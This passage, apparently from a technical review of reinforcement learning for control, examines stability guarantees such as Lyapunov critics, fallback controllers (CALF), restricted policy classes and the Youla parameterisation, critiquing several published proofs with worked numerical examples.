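| Resulting policy | u = −1.618x | u = +0.618x |
| Multiplier of x per step | 0.382 | 2.618 |
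| Actual cost from x = 1 | 4.236 | infinite |

The second critic has zero Bellman error in every state, yet its policy pushes x away from the target. Its value falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function should. From x = 1 it drops by the stage cost of 1.382, from −0.236 to −1.618. But it isn't positive, so it can keep falling forever while x diverges. The negative prediction also shows that the critic is wrong, since a sum of squares can't be negative.

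*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that the problem gets worse with more state variables. For a linear plant with n state variables, the dynamics and cost weights define a matrix with 2n eigenvalues. These come in pairs, λ and 1/λ, such as 0.382 and 2.618 for the scalar plant. Each choice of n eigenvectors generally gives a solution of the Bellman equation, and the corresponding eigenvalues become those of the closed loop. There are therefore at least 2 solutions for one state variable, 6 for two and 924 for six. Only the choice with all n eigenvalues inside the unit circle stabilises the plant.

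They then trained a network on a two-variable linear plant in continuous time, minimising the squared Bellman error at 10,000 sampled states. The mean squared error fell below 0.0001, but the network had learned the unstable solution plus a constant, and its policy made the state diverge. Fixing the correct value on a circle around the target wouldn't rule this out, because adding a suitable constant makes the unstable solution match there too.

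You and colleagues argue that a network is more likely to find an unstable solution because there are so many of them. The count is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many initial networks lead to each solution. Which solution the network finds also depends on the training rule. On the scalar plant, starting the critic at P = 0 and repeatedly replacing P with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on, which converges to the stable solution. Gradient descent on the squared difference between the two sides instead moves P from 0 to −0.236, and reaches the stable solution only from starting values above 1. TD3 and SAC hold the right-hand side fixed during each critic update, so they resemble the first procedure more closely. The failure is therefore most worrying for methods that minimise the whole Bellman error directly, as You and colleagues did.

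Their remedy is a critic that can't be negative:

V(x) = |h(x)|² + ε|x|²,

where x is measured from the target, h is a network whose output is zero there, and ε is a small positive constant. They prove that if such a V solves the undiscounted Bellman equation, its policy stabilises the target. The state also converges if the stage cost is positive everywhere else. In tests on a cartpole and a drone, with five seeds each, both an ordinary network and the positive one reached a low Bellman error, but only the positive one consistently gave a stable controller.

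The theorem applies after learning, and only to an exact solution. With an approximate solution, V still falls in every state where the Bellman error is smaller than the stage cost. However, training checks this error only at sampled states. Close to the target, the stage cost is also so small that even a tiny error may exceed it. Requiring V to be positive doesn't ensure stability when the discount is too heavy, since the scalar plant's optimal cost at γ = 0.2 is positive even though its best policy is unstable.

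### The Lyapunov actor-critic

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, put the decrease condition into the actor's training. Their stage cost c is the expected distance of the next state from the target, or the tracking error if the robot has to follow a path. The algorithm, the Lyapunov actor-critic, alternates between two updates:

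1. It fits a critic L(s, a), built as a sum of squares so that it can't be negative, to an estimate of future cost. This can be the usual Bellman target or the sum of costs over the next N steps.
2. It adjusts the policy until, on average over the collected transitions, L(s′, a′) − L(s, a) + αc is zero or less, where α is a positive constant. A second constraint keeps the policy random enough to explore.

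The actor is trained to find any policy that makes L fall fast enough, with no separate objective of maximising the return. The cost influences it only through L and the term αc. Han and colleagues recommend the Bellman target for complicated systems and the N-step sum for simple dynamics, because the sum gives the critic an explicit target.

Han and colleagues replace the usual check in every state with a single average over the states that the policy visits in the long run. If this average satisfies the inequality, and L lies between two positive multiples of the cost, then by their theorem the expected cost tends to zero, which they call stability in mean cost.

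The average is a weaker test than it looks. Along any run, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its initial one, because the intermediate values cancel. Divided by the length of the run, this difference approaches zero as the run gets longer, and the proof relies on this. Only α times the average cost remains, so the inequality can hold in the limit only if the average cost is already zero, whatever the shape of L. L may still be valuable as a training signal, but it adds little to the certificate.

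The theorem also assumes that the state distribution settles to a single long-run distribution. This assumption rules out a state that grows without limit, the failure one would most like to detect. And if the collected transitions include some from earlier policies, as is usual with replay, the algorithm computes a different average from the one in the theorem.

The guarantee therefore applies to the final policy, and it needs unlimited data from that policy. It doesn't cover training, so Thorat et al. (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, combine the method with guidance from a linear quadratic regulator. The cost also has to include every error that matters, because stability in mean cost doesn't cover errors it omits.

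Han and colleagues report that their policies recovered from disturbances and changed plant parameters on simulated tasks including a cartpole, legged robots and a gene network. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) continues this line of work by making parameters of the stability constraint adjustable during training, while *MSACL* (2025) continues it by using multi-step learning and aiming for exponential convergence.

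### What a finite number of trajectories can show

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* tries to remove the need for unlimited data. It asks for mean square stability, which means that the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero. The test uses M independent trajectories of T steps each. It passes if the average of

L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s)

is at most −ε, where ε and α₃ are positive constants and c is the squared distance, capped at c̄. L is a squared network output plus a small multiple of c, and it never exceeds α₂c for some constant α₂.

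The "probability of stability" in the theorem describes how reliable the test is, not the share of runs on which the plant is stable. A fixed closed loop is either mean square stable or not, and the randomness comes from which trajectories the test samples. A confidence of 95% means that an unstable loop would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

The stated confidence is at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂]²),

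with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the distribution of states takes longer to settle. More trajectories reduce the sampling error. Longer ones reduce a different error, which arises because the early part of a run doesn't represent the plant's long-run behaviour. For a given T and ε, doubling M raises the confidence from 95% to 99.75%.

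But the theorem has a serious problem as printed, and the cause is again that the changes in L cancel. L starts at no more than α₂c̄ and can't become negative, so it can fall by an average of ε per step for at most α₂c̄/ε steps. The theorem also requires

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)).

This lower limit is always above the upper one for runs of at least one step, so no data set can meet both conditions.

The experiment used 20 trajectories of 250 steps, with ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000. The definition of L makes α₂ at least 0.01, so the theorem would require more than 150,000 steps per trajectory. Even if one ignores that requirement and the error from short runs, the formula gives a confidence below one in a billion. Reaching 95% confidence would take over 90 billion trajectories.

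The bound also applies only to a single test of a policy and an L chosen beforehand. The algorithm tests policies until one passes, and each test is another chance for an unstable policy to pass by luck. A finite sample can still support weaker claims, such as an upper limit on the average capped error during runs of a given length.

The learning algorithm, L-REINFORCE, doesn't depend on the theorem being right. Where REINFORCE weights each action by the later costs alone, L-REINFORCE derives its gradient from the test above, which gives each action the weight

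α₃ × (sum of later costs) + L(final state).

L-REINFORCE differs from ordinary REINFORCE in how it penalises the final state. Ordinary REINFORCE treats two runs with the same costs alike, even if one ends far from the target and the other ends close to it. L-REINFORCE penalises the run that ends far away more, because L estimates the discounted cost still to come. If L is c and α₃ is 1, the two algorithms are essentially the same.

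The paper compares L-REINFORCE with REINFORCE on a simulated cartpole, where the controller can push left, push right or do nothing. L-REINFORCE brought the cart and pole close to the target from several starting positions. With REINFORCE, the cart didn't settle at its target position and the pole kept oscillating. These results are encouraging but limited to plotted trajectories for one task. The two algorithms also seem to have used different stage costs, the squared distance for L-REINFORCE and the plain distance for REINFORCE.

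The stability test needs a cost that is zero only at the target. A higher cap c̄ on that cost gives the learner more information when it is far from the target, but the confidence bound then requires more data.

### Allowing small violations

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, separate the stability critic from the cost altogether. Their algorithm, POLYC, is PPO with an extra network V. It trains V by minimising the *Lyapunov risk*, which is V(0)² plus the average over sampled states of

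max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, rate of change of V).

The algorithm estimates the rate of change from consecutive states as (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt, so it doesn't need a model of the plant. It then replaces PPO's usual advantage with

(1 − β) × advantage + β × min(0, −rate of change of V),

where β is between 0 and 1. The second term penalises actions that raise V and has no effect on actions that lower it. The reward can therefore be anything the designer likes, and V is trained without it.

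A low Lyapunov risk does not certify stability, because a network that outputs zero everywhere has zero risk for any plant. The version by Ganai and colleagues excludes this case by requiring V to fall at a constant rate. The policy can also keep raising V in some states if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. Chang and Gao therefore check V after training, using a theorem on *almost Lyapunov functions*.

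This theorem allows V to violate the decrease condition in some places. In the region where V lies between c₁ and c₂, V must fall at a rate of at least aV, for some positive a, except in separate patches that each have a volume of at most ε. If ε is small enough and V can't rise too fast inside the patches, a trajectory passes through them before V can rise much. Trajectories that start some margin below c₂ then stay in the region and end up close to the level c₁. This is a form of practical stability, and it also gives an estimate of the region of attraction.

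Finding the patches involves dividing the state space into cells and testing the centre of each. The cells must be small enough that the rate of change of V can't vary much within one, so choosing their size requires a bound on how quickly that rate varies across the state space. With 100 divisions per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 cells, and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴.

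The safety margin also gets worse as the number of state variables, n, increases, because it contains a term proportional to ε^(1/n). If ε is one millionth, this factor is 0.001 for two variables but about 0.32 for twelve. Chang and Gao apply the method to car and quadrotor control, but a complete check is realistic mainly for small systems. For larger systems, the evidence covers only the sampled states.

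### A correction with the wrong sign

These methods test a policy after training or push it towards stability on average. A controller that learns while the plant is operating needs a stability guarantee from the first step. In 2015, Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha claimed to provide one by adding a fixed correction, called a robustifying term, to the action of an actor-critic controller. In *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021), Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin found an error in the stability proof.

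The plant moves in continuous time according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and the correction is

−K|x|²/(A + |x|²),

where K and A are positive constants. The proof uses the optimal cost V as the Lyapunov function. The correction adds the following term to the rate of change of V:

−(∇V·g) × K|x|²/(A + |x|²).

The proof replaces ∇V·g with a positive upper bound, which makes this term negative in every state. But ∇V·g, which measures whether a positive input raises or lowers V, is positive in some states and negative in others. The correction always pushes in the negative direction, so it helps where ∇V·g is positive and does harm where it is negative.

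Osinenko and colleagues give a counterexample in which the actor has already learned the optimal policy. In its simplest case the plant is

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u,

with stage cost x₂² + u². The optimal cost is V = x₁² + x₂² and the best policy is u = −x₂. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, this policy makes V fall at a rate of 2. With the correction, for K = 3 and A = 1, V rises at a rate of 1 instead. On the line x₁ = 0, this happens only when K is above 2 and x₂ lies in a certain negative range. (The note extends the range up to zero, which is slightly too far.)

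A temporary rise in V doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, and this loop still returns to the target after small disturbances. But with K = 3 it has a second stable equilibrium at x₁ = −2.62 and x₂ = 0, where the correction exactly balances the plant's restoring force. A state that starts near that point settles there, although it would have reached the target without the correction.

According to the note, this approach has no simple fix. One could bound the harm if one knew how far the learned policy was from optimal, but no such bound is available in advance for a neural network.

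### A critic with a fallback controller

Two of the note's authors later developed a method that switches to a known controller whenever the critic fails a test. Yaremenko and colleagues presented an early version in 2022. It required a model of the plant, a known Lyapunov function, and a critic flexible enough to reproduce multiples of that function.

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, removed both requirements but kept the need for a stabilising controller, which may be crude. The algorithm stores the last critic that passed the test, together with its value Q† at that moment. At each step it does the following:

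1. It observes the new state s and looks for critic weights that fit the recorded costs.
2. The new critic's value has to be at least ν below Q†, where ν is a small positive constant. It also has to lie between two fixed multiples of |s|².
3. If such weights exist, the algorithm stores them and lets the learned policy act.
4. If not, it keeps the old critic and the fallback controller acts.

Each successful update lowers Q† by at least ν, and Q† can't fall below zero, so only finitely many updates can succeed. If Q† starts at 10 and ν is 0.1, for example, the limit is 99. After the last successful update, the fallback controller acts alone and brings the state to the goal. Without this limit, switching between the controllers could make the system unstable, which can happen even when each controller is stabilising on its own.

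CALF's guarantee holds in every episode, including the first, and places no conditions on the cost function. A badly chosen cost function may lead to a slow or wasteful path, but the fallback controller still stabilises the system. However, the guarantee requires a fallback controller that already works from every starting state. The theorem also doesn't show that the learned policy would be stable on its own.

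Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had 30 seconds to reach a target area. A patch of difficult ground near the direct route slowed the robot to 1 cm per second and added to the cost. They compared CALF with SARSA, a simple method that learns the value of the policy it is currently following, and with SARSA-m, a modified version that stores a critic only when the constraints happen to hold but has no fallback. Over 25 seeds, CALF always reached the target, SARSA-m reached it in some runs, and SARSA never did. CALF also achieved a lower cost than the fallback controller, which drove through the patch, while CALF's best episodes went around it.

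Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024), in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, repeated the comparison for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and added PPO. They used 20 seeds and at least 40 training episodes, then reproduced the best runs on the real robot. CALF reached the goal in 100% of episodes, SARSA-m in about 50% and PPO in at most 30%.

The experimental setup favours CALF. After pre-training, PPO and SARSA-m performed roughly as well as the fallback controller, but only CALF could use that controller during a run. Forty episodes is also very little experience for PPO. All three learners used γ = 0.9 and chose a new action every 0.1 seconds, which gave them an effective horizon of about one second for a trip that takes at least six. The more informative result is that CALF had a lower cost than the fallback controller, which could already reach the goal.

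The theorem doesn't explain the 100% success rate either. With the published settings, ν was one millionth and Q† started at 0.2 or more, so the limit on successful updates was at least 200,000, while an episode had only about 500 steps. The learned policy could in principle have acted throughout an episode without reaching the goal, and the guarantee would still have held, because it only covers eventual arrival.

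Yaremenko and colleagues also extend the theorem to random plants. If the fallback controller fails with probability at most η from any state, they claim the same bound for CALF. In the proof, they consider the moment when the fallback controller takes over for the last time and assume that it still fails with probability at most η from then on. But whether a handover is the last one depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the fallback controller has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time it takes over, and otherwise recovers until the critic passes again. If the learned policy keeps returning the robot to risky states, ten handovers give a 65% chance of getting stuck. The claim is secure when η is zero, meaning that the fallback controller never fails.

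## Restricting the policy to stabilising controllers

CALF keeps the plant stable by switching to a fallback controller when its critic fails a test, but the learned policy may not stabilise the plant on its own. A designer can instead build the policy so that it stabilises the plant whatever values the policy's parameters take. A bad reward can then make the controller slow or wasteful, but not unstable.

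### Gains that are all stable

Suppose the reward on the scalar plant next x = 2x + u penalises only u² at the current step, which favours the gain k = 0. To keep the policy u = −kx stabilising anyway, the designer can write the gain as

k = 2 + 0.9 tanh θ

and let the learning algorithm adjust θ. Because tanh θ always lies between −1 and 1, k stays between 1.1 and 2.9, inside the stabilising range of 1 to 3. Training on the same reward pushes θ down indefinitely and k towards 1.1, where x still shrinks by 10% per step. Under the cost x² + u², this controller costs about 2.7 times as much as the best one. If the designer had allowed the whole range from 1 to 3, the reward would have pushed k towards 1, where x hardly shrinks at all, so the range needs a margin.

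When a system has more than one state variable, switching between policies that are each stabilising on their own can make the state diverge. For example, if a plant has two state variables and its next state equals the input, one policy could set the input to (2x₂, 0) and another to (0, 2x₁). Either policy alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But alternating between them, starting from (0, 1), takes the state to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on. A learner that changes its policy during a run could cause this divergence. One way to rule it out is to require every permitted action to lower the same Lyapunov function.

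### Choosing among actions that lower a Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto (2002) proposed this requirement in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their main theorem concerns a function L that is positive outside a goal region. If every available action either enters the region or lowers L by at least Δ, the state reaches the region within L/Δ steps, rounded up. The theorem holds however the learner chooses actions, so it also covers random exploration and a learner with a badly wrong value estimate.

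They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with a motor that could produce less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. A torque u changes the energy at the rate ωu, so pushing in the direction of motion raises it. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top. The Lyapunov function is therefore L = 2 − E.

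Perkins and Barto designed two control laws that always raise the pendulum's energy, one with the full torque and one with half of it. Both laws reduce the torque near positions where it would balance gravity and the pendulum could stall. Every second, the learner chose which law to apply. They compared this pair with three less restricted sets of actions, using 25 training runs for each. The learner did not explore during the tests.

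| Available actions | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising laws only | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising laws and constant torques | 96.0% | 19.8 s | timed out at 900 s |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out at 900 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, with no coasting | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out at 900 s |

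The second row shows that giving the learner good actions is not enough if it can also choose bad ones. During training, this learner picked a random action 10% of the time, which guaranteed that it would eventually raise the energy enough. Its longest training trial lasted 80.9 seconds. Without the random actions, it never reached the goal in some tests.

The guarantee covers reaching the top but not staying there in practice. With the motor off, a real pendulum would soon fall, so it would need a separate balancing controller near the top.

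Perkins and Barto made ordinary controllers for a simulated three-joint robot arm safe by letting each one act only while it lowered the Lyapunov function L fast enough. Otherwise, a known stabilising controller took over. The highest total penalty in any test trial was 2,412 with this restriction and 244,510 without it.

### A grid controller that is stable because of its shape

Some restrictions on the policy are simple enough to build into a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) does this for an electricity grid. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics, which can adjust their output within a fraction of a second. The controller at each location measures the local frequency deviation ω and chooses a power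 adjustment u(ω), where a positive u means supplying less power.

The network has to satisfy two conditions. u must increase with ω, and it must be zero when ω is zero. To see why the first condition gives stability, consider the total of the generators' kinetic energy and the potential energy stored in the power lines, both measured relative to the equilibrium. At each location, the controller changes this total at the rate

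−(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)),

where ω* is the equilibrium deviation. If u is increasing, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the controller never adds energy. Natural damping removes energy as well. Cui and colleagues add a small extra term to the energy to prove exponential convergence. The second condition ensures that the controller does nothing when the frequency is correct.

Their network is a piecewise-linear function whose slopes training cannot make negative. The proof does not depend on the strengths of the lines or the layout of the grid, so it is unusually robust to errors in these parts of the model. But the claimed region of attraction is too large. It includes every state in which the phase angles of connected locations differ by less than 90°, whatever their frequencies. The proof shows only that the energy function falls while the angles stay in this range, and a large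 enough frequency deviation could push them out of it.

Cui and colleagues argue that a large penalty on frequency deviations can't replace the structural condition, because training covers only a finite number of trajectories. They trained a network without the condition on a simulated New England grid with 10 generators, using runs of only two seconds. Its training loss converged, but it caused large oscillations in testing, while the network with the condition kept the grid stable. The unrestricted network was trained with the ordinary loss, which already penalised the largest frequency deviation, so the experiment did not test a larger penalty. The simulations also used a more detailed generator model than the proof, so the restricted network's success in them is experimental evidence rather than a consequence of the theorem.

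The restricted network's average loss was 11.39% lower than the best linear controller's and 5.41% lower than that of the same kind of network trained with REINFORCE. The team trained the restricted network by computing gradients through the grid model, which took about 18 minutes, compared with 70 for REINFORCE.

### Adding a learned correction

Many engineers already have a conventional controller that works and want RL to improve it. *Residual RL* adds the output of a learned network to the conventional controller's action. Westenbroek's team trained a correction of this kind for a four-legged robot.

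The sum can be unstable even if the original controller is stable and the network's output is just a fixed multiple of its input. On the scalar plant, the controller u = −1.5x halves x at every step. Adding a learned correction mx gives

next x = (0.5 + m)x,

which diverges for any m above 0.5. The correction reads the state and then changes it, so it creates a second feedback loop around the plant. The first controller's stability proof does not cover this loop.

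One precaution is to cap the correction. If its size never exceeds 0.1, x ends up within 0.2 of the target whatever the network outputs. The cap preserves practical stability but not asymptotic stability, and a tight cap also limits how much the network can improve the controller.

Another option is to keep the learned part out of the feedback loop. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process whose three adjustable inputs are velocity, gain and shift. Velocity mainly drives the output towards its target, while the other two mainly affect energy use and wear. The benchmark's standard reward penalises only energy use and wear, so it encourages inaction. Gu's team added the tracking error to the reward and trained TD3, DDPG and SAC 50 times each.

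The best TD3 policy held the gain at its minimum and the shift at its maximum. The team fixed these two values and let a retuned PI controller handle the velocity. The results over one 200-step test episode were:

| Controller | Return |
|---|---|
| PI controller with neutral gain and shift | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 policy | −204.92 |
| PI controller with the gain and shift found by TD3 | −203.46 |

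Many training runs were much worse than the best one. TD3 and DDPG either nearly solved the task or got stuck, and one failed TD3 policy drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. The hybrid avoids this risk because an engineer can inspect two constants before using them.

Gu and colleagues did not prove that the hybrid is stable. Changing the gain and shift changes the plant that the PI controller controls, so a PI controller that was stable before may not be stable afterwards. The learned values also lie at the ends of their ranges. Testing the four combinations of extreme values with a PI controller might have found them without RL, but the study did not include this comparison.

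### Reacting only to surprises

A correction can be large and still preserve stability if it responds to disturbances instead of to the state. The *Youla parameterisation*, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed for linear systems in the 1970s, uses this idea. Suppose a disturbance w also acts on the scalar plant:

next x = 2x + u + next w.

The controller has four parts:

1. The **base controller** computes −1.5x, which would halve x at every step without disturbances.
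2. The **predictor** uses a model of the plant to calculate what x should be now, given the previous x and u. It subtracts this from the actual x. If the model is exact, the difference is the disturbance w, or the "surprise".
3. The **learned block** M turns the current and past surprises into a correction v.
4. The **sum** u = −1.5x + v goes to the plant.

Substituting this input gives

next x = 0.5x + v + next w.

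The correction v depends only on the disturbances, which the controller's actions do not affect, so v adds an outside input to a stable loop without creating a new loop. If M is stable, disturbances that die out produce corrections that die out, and x also returns to zero.

Suppose M multiplies the current surprise by 100, and the plant starts at x = 1 with no later disturbances. The starting state counts as the first surprise, so x jumps to 100.5 at the next step, then falls to 50.25, 25.1 and so on. The control is terrible but stable. If the same multiplier were applied to x itself, x would grow about a hundredfold at every step.

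This form also includes the best controller, u = −1.618x. To imitate it, M has to supply the difference between that controller's input and the base controller's. After a surprise of 1, the difference starts at −0.118 and is multiplied by 0.382 at each step, so M is stable. To imitate u = 0, M would have to output 1.5, 3, 6 and so on. Such an M is unstable, so the learner cannot choose it.

*Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) proves a version for nonlinear plants when the controller can measure the full state. It first shows that any stable M preserves stability if the base loop remains stable when it receives additional inputs. If the base controller is also stable on its own, every stabilising policy has this form for some stable M. Stability here means that disturbances of finite total size produce states and inputs of finite total size.

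Their work builds on *system-level synthesis*, which designs the responses to a disturbance instead of the controller. With the best gain on the scalar plant, a disturbance of 1 produces the sequence 1, 0.382, 0.146, … in x and −1.618, −0.618, −0.236, … in u. A designer can choose both sequences directly, provided they satisfy the plant equation and decay to zero. For nonlinear plants, both conditions are hard to enforce during training. Furieri and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from a base controller and learning only M.

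Their M is a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), a neural network with memory that can remain stable for any values of its trainable parameters. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train it with no stability check after each update.

### Tests of the Youla form

*React to Surprises* extends the approach to nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements. An *observer*, which estimates the state from past measurements and inputs, replaces the simple predictor. The learned block receives the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The paper calls the resulting controller a Youla-REN and tests it on three simulated problems.

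The cost in the first problem penalises only the size of the input, so the best unrestricted policy is to do nothing, which leaves the loop unstable. Over 10 training runs, the Youla-REN kept the loop stable and greatly reduced the cost compared with the base controller, cutting control effort only as far as stability allowed.

The second problem is a standard linear example in which the optimal controller lies very close to the edge of stability. The experiment compared the Youla-REN with residual RL, using the same base controller and kind of network. Residual RL produced unstable policies during training. Some later policies scored better than the base controller over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN approached the optimal cost smoothly and remained stable in the longer tests.

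The third problem is a cartpole whose pole has an unknown mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. A residual controller with a standard memory network worked well for most masses but became unstable for light poles. The Youla-REN stayed stable over the whole range, but it needed an additional limit on the learned block because its observer's model no longer matched every plant.

### When the model is wrong

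The stability argument requires surprises that don't depend on the controller's own actions. Suppose the scalar plant is really next x = 2.2x + u, while the predictor assumes 2x + u. Even with no disturbance, each surprise is now 0.2 times the previous x. If M multiplies surprises by m, the closed loop becomes

next x = 0.7x + 0.2m × (previous x).

This is stable only for m between −5 and 1.5. A multiplier of 100, which was safe with an exact model, now makes x diverge.

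The *small-gain theorem* gives a robust way to limit M. It guarantees stability if every signal shrinks on a full trip around the loop. In this example, the path from the correction back to the surprises multiplies a signal's size by at most 0.67, so the loop is stable for any M that multiplies it by less than 1.5. If the correction acted on x directly, the limit would be 0.3.

*React to Surprises* applies the same test to the cartpole. With its settings, the Youla correction can have a gain more than 200 times as large as a residual correction with the same guarantee. In the experiments, the residual version with this guarantee performed much worse, because the tighter gain limit meant it could improve only slightly on the base controller.

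Other restrictions can also allow for model error. If the multiplier of the scalar plant could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, limiting k to between 1.3 and 2.7 makes x shrink by at least 10% per step in every case. The original range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not, since k = 1.1 would make x grow by 10% per step if the multiplier were 2.2. Perkins and Barto suggest using a single Lyapunov function for a whole set of plants, though they only conjecture that their method would carry over. *Designing System Level Synthesis Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) designs the controller from a polynomial approximation of the plant and shows that the true closed loop is also stable with respect to disturbances.

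These methods need a bound on the model error. If the real error exceeds that bound, the stability guarantee no longer applies, and this may not show in the reward during training.

### Actuator limits and wrong targets

Restricting the policy can't make up for a motor that is too weak. If the input to the scalar plant is limited to between −1 and 1, then x grows from any starting point above 1, even under the strongest correction, u = −1. Every gain between 1 and 3 still stabilises the plant from starting points between −1 and 1, but no controller can stabilise it from further out.

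Actuator limits can also make a stable M unsafe. If the system starts at x = 0.5 with the multiplier of 100, the controller commands an input of about 49, but the motor delivers only 1, and x moves to 2, from which it can't recover. Capping the correction below 0.5 would prevent this for every starting point between −1 and 1.

It helps to design for actuator limits from the start. Perkins and Barto designed their energy-raising laws for the weak motor. The grid controller clips its output to the available power, and an increasing function still never decreases after clipping, so the energy argument still applies. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable* (2026) considers controllers that only need to stabilise the plant near its equilibrium, and combines a linear controller with a learned nonlinear part.

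A stabilising policy can also make the system settle away from its target. If a sensor on the scalar plant reads 0.1 too high, the policy u = −kx brings x to −0.2 at k = 2 and to −1.1 at k = 1.1. The closed loop is stable in both cases, but at k = 1.1, near the edge of the permitted range, the final error is 11 times the sensor error. The grid controller has a similar limitation, because the frequency settles exactly at its nominal value only if supply and demand balance without the controller's action. Cui and colleagues assume that a slower control system restores this balance.

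*React to Surprises* partly addresses the problem by using *contraction* instead of stability around a known point. In a contracting system, any two trajectories with the same outside inputs converge to each other. The designer doesn't have to specify where they settle, and the learned block can move the resting point. On the scalar plant with the base controller, a constant correction of 0.1 moves the resting point by 0.2. The reward then has to specify the right resting point, so an error in measuring the target matters again.

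Contraction is also a stronger requirement, and the Youla form does not always preserve it. In the paper's example, which has a nonlinear plant and a constant unknown disturbance, a stable learned block leads to different long-run trajectories from different starting states. The trajectories remain bounded, and the bound depends on the size of the disturbance.

### What the restriction costs

Restricting the policy can exclude the best controller. In Perkins and Barto's experiments, the restricted pendulum learner took 21.0 seconds in the final tests, about 6% longer than the learner that could also choose constant torques. It was slower because it had to raise the pendulum's energy at every moment. When the pendulum slows down near the end of a swing, the motor can add little energy. It's faster to push against the motion briefly, turn the pendulum around sooner and spend more time moving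 fast, but the restricted learner can't do this. On the robot arm, the restricted learner's final average cost was 320, compared with 284 for the unrestricted one.

The restricted pendulum learner still beat always using the stronger energy-raising law, which took 24.8 seconds. It also performed well from the beginning, while the least restricted learner failed in half of its first ten tests. For a machine that has to learn while operating, this early reliability could easily justify losing a few per cent of final performance.

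The Youla form can in principle avoid excluding good controllers. For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants with full state measurements, *React to Surprises* proves that it covers every controller that makes the closed loop contracting and limits how strongly the loop responds to disturbances. A finite network can represent only some of these controllers, and the limits needed to tolerate model error exclude more. The loss is harder to judge for the grid controller. Its local controllers each respond only to the current frequency at their own location, and Cui and colleagues did not compare them with the best controller that could use memory or measurements from elsewhere.

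The larger drawback is often the knowledge needed to define the restriction. Perkins and Barto needed a Lyapunov function and actions that lower it. The Youla form needs a stabilising base controller, a good observer and a reasonably accurate model, so a designer can use it with RL to improve a controller that already works, but not to obtain a first stabilising controller.

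## Learning from signals other than a hand-written reward

A designer needs a stabilising base controller or a Lyapunov function to restrict a policy to stabilising controllers, but often has neither. Several proposals instead leave the policy unrestricted and change the signal it learns from. That signal may come from the plant's own dynamics, a reference for the desired motion, limits stated in physical units, or a reward written by a language model. (The Lyapunov-like reward that Ganai and colleagues learned from an expert's recordings is a related idea.) All these proposals still need some knowledge from the designer, and so far only experiments support them, with no proof that the trained controller stabilises the plant.

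### Rewarding sensitivity

*SuPLE* (Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) builds a reward from *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how fast small disturbances grow. If every state in a tiny ball around a state s follows the plant's dynamics for a time t, the ball stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. If one axis grows by a factor p, its exponent is log₂(p)/t, the number of doublings per unit of time. The usual definition lets t go to infinity, and the exponents then no longer depend on the starting state. A *truncated* exponent stops after a fixed number of steps, so it still depends on s and can serve as a reward. The SuPLE reward is the sum of the positive truncated exponents.

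For a frictionless pendulum 1 m long, small errors near the upright position grow about 23-fold per second, or 4.5 doublings. If the pendulum hangs down and has some friction, small errors eventually die out, so the reward there is zero over a long enough horizon. A learner therefore gets more reward near the top and has to stay there to keep getting it. The same reward covers both the swing-up and the balancing, and nobody has to specify where the top is.

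A Lyapunov function proves convergence, whereas a positive Lyapunov exponent means that neighbouring trajectories separate. SuPLE trains the policy to drive the plant to the state where, without control, it would diverge fastest. Whether the policy can then hold the plant there depends on the learning algorithm.

Nguyen's team trained SAC on a pendulum, a cartpole and a double pendulum, starting from the hanging position. They compared SuPLE with three other rewards: the largest Lyapunov exponent alone, a quadratic error, and a sparse reward for reaching the target. All four rewards worked on the single pendulum, but only SuPLE worked on the double pendulum. When training also started from random positions, all four solved the double pendulum. The other rewards had therefore failed because learning stalled, and SuPLE's advantage was in guiding exploration.

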